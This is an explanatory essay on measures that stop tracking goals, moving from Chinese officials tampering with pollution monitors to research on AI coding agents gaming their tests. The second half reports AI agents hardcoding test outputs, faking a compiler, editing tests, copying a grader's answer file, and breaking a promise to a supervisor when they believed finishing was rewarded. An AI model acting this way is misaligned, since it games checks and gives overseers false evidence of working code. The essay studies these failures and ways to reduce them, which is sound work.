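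Of the 74 cities with complete enough data to study individually, 33 had a statistically significant upward step, and in 12 the step exceeded 75 µg/m³. Poorer and more polluted cities under-reported more. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time, so officials had the most reason to falsify it. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent at the switch, and reported sulphur dioxide did not rise significantly.

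The altered readings also varied less than the unaltered ones. The standard deviation of monthly PM10 rose by about 42 per cent after automation, so anyone who judged the data by their scatter would have preferred the false figures. Tracking readings over time can reveal luck, as it did with school scores, but it cannot expose an official who lowers the reading on every bad day.

### Cleaning the air around the monitor

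Officials who could no longer change the figures could still alter the air that reached the instrument. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that local officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the stations' samplers, and sometimes removed it when the readings became too low to be believable. Caixin Global's *What Bad Air?* (2018) reports that Shaoyang sent two trucks to spray water vapour near two stations during a bout of smog. Sixth Tone reports that two sanitation officials in Shizuishan received public warnings in a similar case. It also cites engineers' estimates that such mist cannons can reduce PM10 by 20 per cent and PM2.5, the finer particles, by 5 per cent.

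According to SowetanLIVE's *China punishes officials for tampering with smog monitoring* (2018), the environment ministry treated spraying at a sampling point as interference even if officials did not admit intending it and the data did not visibly change. These cases prove that interference continued, but not how common it was. A more precise instrument would not have prevented it, because the air beside the monitor really was cleaner and the monitor measured it correctly.

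Officials could also clean that air by legitimate means. Axbard and Deng (2020), in *Informed Enforcement*, studied 177 smaller cities that got their first monitors in 2015. They collected 55,000 records of action against firms that broke environmental rules and compared firms at different distances from a monitor. Before the monitors arrived, distance from the future site made no difference to a firm's chance of being punished for air pollution. Afterwards, a firm within 10 kilometres was 0.78 percentage points more likely to face action in a given year than one further away, an increase equal to 60 per cent of the average rate of 1.3 per cent. They detected no effect beyond about 15 kilometres.

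In the version published in 2024, Axbard and Deng estimate the increase at about 72 per cent of the average. La Nauze and Tan (2024) reproduced that estimate in *A Comment on "Informed Enforcement"* and found it robust.

This concentration of effort did some good. Officials took especially strict action against major polluters near monitors, and they acted more in dry years, when pollution was worse. Each additional monitor reduced pollution across the whole city by about 3 per cent, as measured by satellite. The monitors probably caused this reduction, because the government assigned them by a formula based on population and built-up area, and cities just large enough to qualify for more monitors had cleaner air than those just below the cut-off. The effect came from cities whose mayors were young enough to hope for promotion, and the same ambition had led officials to falsify readings.

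Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that after automation, pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor was 3.2 per cent lower than in areas further away. But a summary of the study, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), reports that the effect on the city as a whole was small and not statistically significant. The researchers found 121 government documents, from 72 cities, that ordered special measures near monitors, such as traffic restrictions and dust suppression. Satellites also detected less industrial heat and more humid air near monitors.

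The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before. This is the best evidence that some of the effort that had gone into falsifying readings shifted to the areas around the monitors.

The two studies may disagree about citywide pollution because they make different comparisons. Axbard and Deng estimate the effect of wider coverage by comparing cities with more and fewer monitors. Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of automation, which for many cities mainly made existing readings harder to alter. Wider coverage would plausibly reduce citywide pollution more than automation would. But this explanation is only a guess, because the studies also cover different cities and use different satellite measures.

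Rivers provide a clearer test, because a water monitor registers only the pollution that comes from upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compared firms just upstream of a monitoring station with firms just downstream. The upstream firms emitted 57 per cent less pollution and were 24 per cent less productive, according to EPIC's *Productivity in Polluting Industries*. Improving the station's chemical tests would not let it detect what factories discharge downstream.

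Even so, much of the improvement in China's air was real. Greenstone, He and colleagues report in *China's War on Pollution* that national PM2.5 levels fell by about 40 per cent in the five years after 2013, and that satellite data show similar declines. Where officials favoured the areas around monitors, the readings overstated the progress, but air quality still improved nationally.

### Doing business with the monitor's operator

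At first the cities ran the new automatic stations. In 2016 the ministry handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid. It gave each firm cities scattered across several provinces so that no firm would grow too close to local officials. Axbard and Deng found that after the change, readings agreed better with satellite data and each extra monitor had a larger effect on enforcement and pollution.

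Cities could still offer an operator other work. Fisman and colleagues studied contracts between local environmental bureaus and the six firms. After the handover, the chance of a city signing with its own operator in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came mainly from cities whose party secretary was young enough to be promoted.

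After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5 per cent, while satellite measurements did not change significantly. Air-pollution enforcement against firms near the stations also fell by 2.2 percentage points relative to firms 30 to 45 kilometres away. Most of that gap came from more enforcement against the distant firms, which tended to be smaller and less polluting.

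Fisman and colleagues conclude that cities gave contracts in return for favourable readings. They have no direct evidence of a bargain, but the timing and the satellite comparison are hard to explain innocently.

| What officials did | Estimated size | Change in satellite data |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reported before automation | 35 µg/m³, or 35% of the later average | None at the switch |
| Favoured the areas around monitors | Pollution 3.2% lower within 3 km | The estimate itself comes from satellites |
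| Gave contracts to the stations' operators | Reported pollution 3.3–5% lower | None detected |

Fisman and colleagues found far less distortion than automation exposed, even though they measured it in the cities that had such contracts. The estimates cover different cities and pollutants, so subtracting one from another would be meaningless.

### Noise and distortion

A measure can be noisy, or it can reward the wrong mix of activities. The economist George Baker modeled the harm from each fault separately in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002).

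Suppose an official divides effort among several activities, and let the vector a list the effort spent on each. The true value of the work is f·a, which means multiplying the effort on each activity by its value and adding up the results. The measure is g·a plus noise with variance σ², where g lists how much each activity moves the measure. The official gets b times the measure on top of a fixed salary, and the effort costs them |a|²/2. The best b follows in a few steps:

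1. An extra unit of effort on an activity earns b times its entry in g. The official increases each effort until the extra cost equals the extra pay, so a = bg. Noise does not affect this choice, because it is the same whatever the official does.
2. The work is then worth b(f·g), and the effort costs b²|g|²/2.
3. Noise makes the pay uncertain. An official with risk aversion r needs rb²σ²/2 in compensation for bearing that risk.
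4. The surplus is b(f·g) − b²(|g|² + rσ²)/2, which is highest at

b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²).

If the government could reward true value directly and without noise, the official would choose a = f and the surplus would be |f|²/2. With the best b, the measure achieves a fraction of this ideal equal to

cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²),

where θ is the angle between f and g. The angle is zero when the measure rewards every activity in proportion to its true value.

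Suppose a unit of cleaning near the monitors is worth 0.6 and a unit elsewhere is worth 0.8, but the measure counts only cleaning near the monitors, at 1 per unit. Then cos θ is 0.6. If rσ² is 1, the best b is 0.3 and the surplus is 18 per cent of the ideal. Removing the noise entirely raises the best b to 0.6 and the surplus to 36 per cent. More precise measurement cannot raise the surplus further, because the remaining loss comes from leaving cleaning elsewhere out of the measure.

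Other improvements can raise the ceiling. This example adds a third activity, falsifying the readings, which has no true value. The numbers are again invented, and each row assumes a noiseless measure with the best b.

| Measure | Effect on M per unit of effort: cleaning near monitors, cleaning elsewhere, falsifying | Share of the ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that officials can alter | 1, 0, 2 | 7% |
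| Readings that officials cannot alter | 1, 0, 0 | 36% |
| The same, with some monitors elsewhere | 1, 0.5, 0 | 80% |

Tamper resistance raises the ceiling by removing the reward for falsifying, and coverage raises it by rewarding more of the useful work.

### When precision makes matters worse

In Baker's model, extra precision never hurts if the government chooses b well. It also does not hurt if b stays fixed, because the official's effort is unchanged and the pay becomes less risky. It can hurt if the government responds to the extra precision by relying on the measure more than its fit with the goal justifies.

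A government that mistakes the measure for the goal would see noise as the only problem, so it would set b at |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²) and raise b as the noise falls. The table shows the actual surplus as a share of the ideal for two values of cleaning near the monitors. The value of cleaning elsewhere varies so that the ideal surplus stays the same.

| Noise, rσ² | b the government chooses | Surplus if cleaning near monitors is worth 0.6 | Surplus if it is worth 0.4 |
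|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 5% | −5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 10% | −10% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 20% | −20% |

In the third column, precision helps even this mistaken government, though the government gets much less than the 36 per cent that the best b would give. In the last column, every reduction in noise makes the outcome worse, because noise had made the government cautious and so limited the harm from its mistake. The surplus is b(f·g − |g|²/2), so precision hurts whenever f·g is less than half of |g|².

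The air still gets cleaner in both columns, but the last one shows a loss because the extra cleaning costs more than it is worth. In this model, the goal itself would fall only if the measure rewarded something that damages the goal, or if effort on one activity took effort away from another.

### Tasks that compete for attention

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study jobs in which activities compete for a worker's attention. Economists had usually treated incentive pay as a way to motivate work and share risk, but the paper points out that it also directs attention among the parts of a job. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect their curiosity and creative thinking.

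Suppose an official would work 10 hours a week for a fixed salary and does not mind how the hours are divided. The city needs both air-quality work and another task that nobody can measure, and the value to the city is the square root of the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a fixed salary, the official can split the time evenly, which gives a value of 5. If the government adds even a small reward for measured air quality, the official spends all 10 hours on air quality. M rises and G falls to zero, even if air quality is measured perfectly.

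This example is extreme because the official is indifferent between the tasks. Someone who cared about the neglected task would give it up less readily. But it explains how a fixed salary can be the best arrangement even when one part of the job is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, so that a strong incentive for one does not draw effort from the other.

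They show that the right incentive for one task depends on how well the others can be measured. If two tasks compete for attention and the neglected one becomes easier to measure, the employer can safely reward both more strongly.

China's environmental targets fit this account. For a long time the central government judged local officials mainly on economic growth, so they put less effort into controlling pollution. Air-quality targets gave officials a reason to attend to both, but only to the extent that the readings weren't manipulated. When officials could lower a city's reported pollution by befriending an operator, they had less reason to act against large polluters that also contributed to growth.

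### Why higher stakes make a measure less informative

The models by Baker and by Holmstrom and Milgrom describe what people do when a measure affects their pay. A government may also want to learn from the measure, for example which cities have the cleanest air. In *Muddled Information* (2019), Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik explain why this becomes harder as more depends on the result.

In their model, people differ in their natural level of performance, which they would show if nothing depended on the measure, and in their ability to game it. If everyone were equally good at gaming, everyone would inflate their score by the same amount, and an observer could subtract it. When gaming ability varies, the observer cannot tell whether a high score reflects good performance or skilful gaming.

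A simple version shows the effect of the stakes. Let s be the stakes, and let the observer raise their estimate of a person's performance by β for each extra point of M. Inflating a score by x points earns sβx and costs x²/(2γ), where γ is the person's gaming ability. The best choice is x = sβγ, so

M = natural performance + sβγ.

Suppose natural performance and gaming ability vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The part of M that comes from gaming then has a variance of s²β². An observer who makes the best linear estimate sets β equal to the share of the variance in M that reflects natural performance, which gives

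β = 1 / (1 + s²β²).

| Stakes s | Share of the variance in M that reflects natural performance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 20% |

Every row assumes a perfect instrument. At s = 2, removing a random error with a variance of 1 raises the share from 39 to 50 per cent. If nobody gamed the measure, removing the same error would raise it from 50 to 100 per cent. Gaming cancels part of the gain because the observer gives more weight to a more precise reading, which increases the reward for gaming and raises the variance due to gaming from about 0.6 to 1.

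The Chinese data are consistent with this. Cities varied in how much they under-reported pollution, so their ranking by reported pollution depended partly on how honestly they reported. Data on the lower-stakes pollutants showed little or no manipulation. Half of the cities that Axbard and Deng studied had a "background" monitor outside the built-up area, whose readings did not count towards officials' evaluations. They found suggestive evidence that officials manipulated these monitors' readings less.

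If the observer ignores a measure, people have no reason to game it, but the information in it is wasted. Frankel and Kartik examine a compromise in a later paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. The observer commits in advance to giving the measure less weight than the data seem to justify. In the example with s = 2 and no random error, the observer would normally use a weight of 0.5, and the average squared error of their estimates would be 0.50. Committing to a weight of about 0.42 reduces the error to 0.46, because people game the measure less. The commitment has to be credible, because the observer will be tempted to give the scores more weight once they are in, and people who expect this will game them as before.

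## Coding agents graded by tests: does a stronger optimizer widen the gap?

AI agents now write programs too long for anyone to review in full, so developers rely on automated tests to tell whether the code works. Each test runs the program on some input and checks the result. The goal G is a program that meets its specification, the written description of what it must do, and the proxy M is the share of tests it passes. Like the Chinese officials who ran their own pollution monitors, an agent that can read and run its tests may be able to raise M without improving G.

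A "stronger optimizer" could mean a more capable model, a longer search for code that passes the tests, or more reinforcement learning. Researchers have studied all three, and each affected the gap between M and G differently.

### How a faulty program passes

Many faulty programs pass a small set of tests even when nobody is trying to game the tests. HumanEval, a standard benchmark from 2021, consists of 164 short Python functions for a model to write. In 2023 the EvalPlus project expanded its tests about 80-fold to cover more inputs, and many programs that had passed the original tests failed the larger set. Most of the mistakes this exposed were ordinary bugs, because models usually wrote each function in one go without running the tests.

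An agent that can see the tests can fit its program to them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 30 tasks, ranging from a text parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees the specification and a set of tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests combine the features in ways the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether it can join tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. A reference program passes both sets, so a perfect score is possible. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one, with the hidden rate standing in for G.

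In the most blatant case, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It instead wrote a program that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored copies of their correct outputs. This program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not work together. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they accept that a failure like this is not deliberate. Much of what they measure is unfinished work that the visible tests missed. The gap can also be misleadingly small. Some compilers that did not work at all had a gap of zero.

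They also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed all of the more than 900 programs in the well-known test suite its developers had used. It then passed 97.8 per cent of the visible SpecBench tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected. The developers' suite contained only valid programs, so another 900 such tests would not have exposed the fault. Half of the hidden tests also came from that suite, which gave this compiler an advantage. If it passed all of those, it passed only about 66 per cent of the rest.

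### More capable models

Every model Zhao and colleagues tried could reach a nearly perfect score on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, had smaller gaps between the two scores, but every model had a gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points when running Opus 4.6.

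The gap grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length predicted the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), since some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways. A more capable model can therefore have a smaller gap on every task and still have a larger gap overall if developers give it longer programs to write.

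In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) looked more directly for gaming. They first released their benchmark in November 2025 and later added newer models. The benchmark has 154 hard programming problems, and the agent can read and edit the tests. The researchers kept some tests hidden, checked for edits and had language models judge the code, then reviewed suspicious cases themselves. They counted an agent as reward hacking if it wrote answers to particular tests into its program or changed the tests to its advantage.

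| Agent | Reward hacking on 145 clear problems | Reward hacking on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 |

On the ambiguous problems, the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the instructions. Sometimes they accept only one of several correct answers, chosen arbitrarily, so an honest agent has almost no chance of passing. Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the contrast is large. Models trained with answer checkers could avoid a mistaken rejection only by giving the correct answer in another form, but a coding agent that can see the expected output can copy it.

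Among Anthropic's reasoning models, newer and more capable versions gamed both kinds of problem less, but Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all developers. They warn that the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so the models may now game harder tasks instead.

At least one later model does not fit a general decline. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating that the independent evaluator METR had recorded for any public model in the same set-up.

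### More search against the same tests

A longer search increases the optimization pressure without changing the model, whereas comparing models changes many things at once. In SpecBench, a search program repeatedly prompts the agent to improve its code. Some versions also use the visible score to choose which code to develop further or keep. More steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it grew late in the search, especially among the worst runs.

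The run that produced the fake compiler shows how this can happen. At an earlier step, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search replaced it with the stored answers because they scored 97 per cent on the visible tests. M rose by 44 points and G fell by 43, which is harm in the sense used for the basketball club. A lack of skill cannot explain the fall, because the same model had already written the better program.

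Zhao and colleagues report a similar pattern from an earlier study of agents that tried to speed up short routines for graphics processors. M was the speed of the routine on its own, and G was the speed of training a whole model that used it. M had improved without any improvement in G on 26.4 per cent of tasks after 10 steps and on 57.8 per cent after 100. Some of these cases were probably real improvements to the routine that made no difference to training speed, so the figures are not rates of cheating. The increase suggests that the agents found many of the real gains early and then increasingly selected changes that improved only M.

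This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy did not overoptimize more, because that comparison varied the policy's size, not how strongly it was optimized.

### More reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, unlike search, changes the model itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as analysing logs and building a small prediction system. Each task could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

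DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6 per cent. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The difference in their rates is too large to put down to chance, but reinforcement learning may not be its only cause. R1-Zero also missed the example answers, which may have taught V3 to follow instructions in the ordinary way, so Thaman calls the result an association. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also went through reinforcement learning, yet its rate on these tasks was very low.

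*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* comes closer to a causal test. It describes four games with loopholes that models often learned to exploit through reinforcement learning, without any instruction to do so. Because the designers planted the loopholes deliberately, the experiment cannot show how often ordinary training contains them.

Højmark and colleagues studied *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. It is hard to observe, because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intended will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs:

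1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents in which the grader prefers one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and the developer prefers the alternative. They wrote a second set with the preferences swapped.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and recorded how often each used double quotation marks.

The first copy's rate minus the second's is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the developer, and about zero if it ignores both. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and users, and between the grader and an invented European law.

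They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. When the documents put two of the other authorities in conflict, the difference changed little during training. This makes it less likely that the later versions had merely learned the documents better, since that should have widened all the differences. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

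In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Training had therefore made its honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded, rather than simply making it less honest.

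*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) did not find the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. This was a course project on one family of models, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not increase reward-seeking. The two training runs differed in many ways, and the comparison cannot show which differences mattered.

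### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) partly explains how a habit can spread when nobody rewards it. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which selection changes the average level of a trait by the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. In a small simulation where reward depended only on the quality of an action, a trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. A trait that never appeared in any action could not spread.

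In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine one possible pressure, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare.

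An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has a narrow habit for each environment, such as adding error handling to one kind of program, and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Each narrow habit starts with 100 times the weight of the general one. Each training step raises the weight of every habit that works in that step's environment by 1%.

Over 1,000 steps in a single environment, both habits grow about 21,000-fold, so the narrow one keeps its lead. If the same 1,000 steps are spread over 100 environments, each narrow habit gets only 10 steps and grows by about 10 per cent. The general habit works in every environment, so it still grows 21,000-fold and ends up with about 190 times the weight of any narrow one.

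Training in varied environments favours strategies that work in all of them, and both reward-seeking and honestly trying to do the task fit that description. If the grader is always right, the two earn the same reward, and variety favours them equally. Variety is a reason to expect gaming only if the grader makes mistakes that a model can detect, because only those mistakes give reward-seeking an advantage. Varied training may add more such mistakes, but this depends on how carefully developers build each environment.

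### Reconciling the findings

How often an agent games its tests depends on whether it can do the task honestly, whether it can find a flaw in the tests, and whether it is disposed to use one. Let a be the chance that it solves the task, f the chance that it finds a flaw and d the chance that it uses a flaw it has found. If the agent always tries an honest solution first, the rate of gaming is

(1 − a) × f × d.

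In the following invented example, the stronger model is better at solving tasks and at finding flaws in the tests, but each model exploits half of the flaws it finds.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a flaw | 10% | 40% |
| Solves an easy task | 50% | 90% |
| Games an easy task | 2.5% | 2% |
| Solves a hard task | 10% | 30% |
| Games a hard task | 4.5% | 14% |

On the easy tasks, the stronger model looks slightly better behaved, although its disposition is the same. On the hard tasks it games the tests about three times as often. Gabor and colleagues could not rule out this possibility. Thaman found some evidence for it in models whose rates were near zero on the standard tasks but higher on harder variants.

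Agents sometimes cheat before trying to solve a task honestly. In one of Thaman's examples, an agent running o3 found a file with the grader's answers and copied them. When Thaman removed access to the file, it solved the task honestly. For such an agent the rate is f × d, which greater skill at the task does not reduce. In the invented example, the rate would rise from 5 per cent for the weaker model to 20 per cent for the stronger one, on easy and hard tasks alike.

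None of the studies varies just one of the three quantities:

| Comparison | What the researchers varied | What may have changed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, between models | General capability | Training and disposition; the gap also counts honest failures |
| Zhao and colleagues, between search steps | Time spent working against the visible tests | Chances to find real improvements as well as flaws |
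| Gabor and colleagues, between models | Model and release date | Skill, ability to find flaws and disposition |
| Gabor and colleagues, clear or ambiguous problems | Whether an honest solution can pass | Which problems the agent faces |
| Thaman, DeepSeek siblings | Everything after pretraining | Reinforcement learning, example answers and skill |
| Højmark and colleagues, versions of o3 | Amount of training and beliefs about the grader | Skill and perhaps recall of the documents |

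Stronger models have smaller gaps in SpecBench, but this is mainly evidence about skill, since few of the failures were deliberate. The o3 experiment is the best evidence about disposition, because it compares copies of the same model that differ only in what they have learned about the grader. It doesn't test the ability to find flaws, because the documents told the model what the grader rewarded. Both results can be right, because a model could become better at writing databases and more inclined to do what its grader rewards in the same training run.

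The studies could separate these quantities better by using tasks that nobody can pass honestly. Thaman describes an existing benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which any passing program must be an exploit. This sets *a* to zero for every model, but a low exploit rate could still mean either that the model found no flaw or that it declined to use one. Showing every agent the same flaw would also hold *f* constant, so the remaining differences would reflect each agent's disposition to use it.

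### What better tests change

Zhao and colleagues tried the obvious fix for SpecBench's visible tests, which was to add tests for combinations of features. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it rose by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests of closely connected code, and on several other tasks it barely changed. They argue that extra tests help an agent that has the skill but lacked feedback. An agent without the skill can still fit its program to the longer list of tests.

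Making the tests harder to tamper with had a more consistent effect. Thaman made simple changes to the environment, such as cutting off access to files the agent did not need. This reduced the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 88 per cent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The agents completed as many tasks as before. Closing a flaw can lower f even for an agent that would use any flaw it found.

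But designers can close only the flaws they know about or block by accident, so a more capable agent, or one that searches for longer, may find others. For a very capable agent, the information bound described earlier suggests that an outcome-based score might have to be correct in an impractically large number of cases.

Better tests during training can also make a model less inclined to cheat, because an exploit that never earns a reward is not reinforced. Even a little exposure to cheating may matter. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment, Countdown-Code, in which cheating in 1 per cent of the example answers led to severe gaming during later reinforcement learning. Removing examples of cheating and closing flaws in the tests before training starts should therefore do more good than closing the same flaws afterwards.

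When tests are accurate, a model that seeks reward earns as much as an honest one, so it has no reason to stop attending to its grader. Højmark and colleagues add that if developers penalise such a model for a particular fault, it may learn only that graders check for that fault. It would then behave better wherever it expected the check, but could still look for flaws in the grading elsewhere.

Asking an agent to examine its own work did not reliably help either. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, agents still worked towards the same visible score, but reviewed their progress for signs of gaming each time it improved. The share of tasks where only M improved fell from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent on the graphics routines, but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent on a set of optimization problems.

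Hidden tests can reveal gaming without removing the motive for it, but they miss some cases. Gabor and colleagues drew their hidden tests at random from the same pool as the visible ones, so both sets missed the same kinds of errors. Three of Claude's solutions used a shortcut that does not work in general, yet passed every visible and hidden test. Language models that read the code did better. Two of the seven models used as judges made no mistakes on the clear problems, although there were only 12 true cases to find.

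If a developer chooses agents by their scores on the hidden tests, those tests become part of M. This would help at first. In the compiler run, it would have kept the genuine program, which scored 43 per cent on the hidden tests, over the stored answers, which scored zero. Over many rounds, however, selection would favour agents that suit those particular tests, even if no agent ever saw them, and the developer would need new tests to measure the gap.
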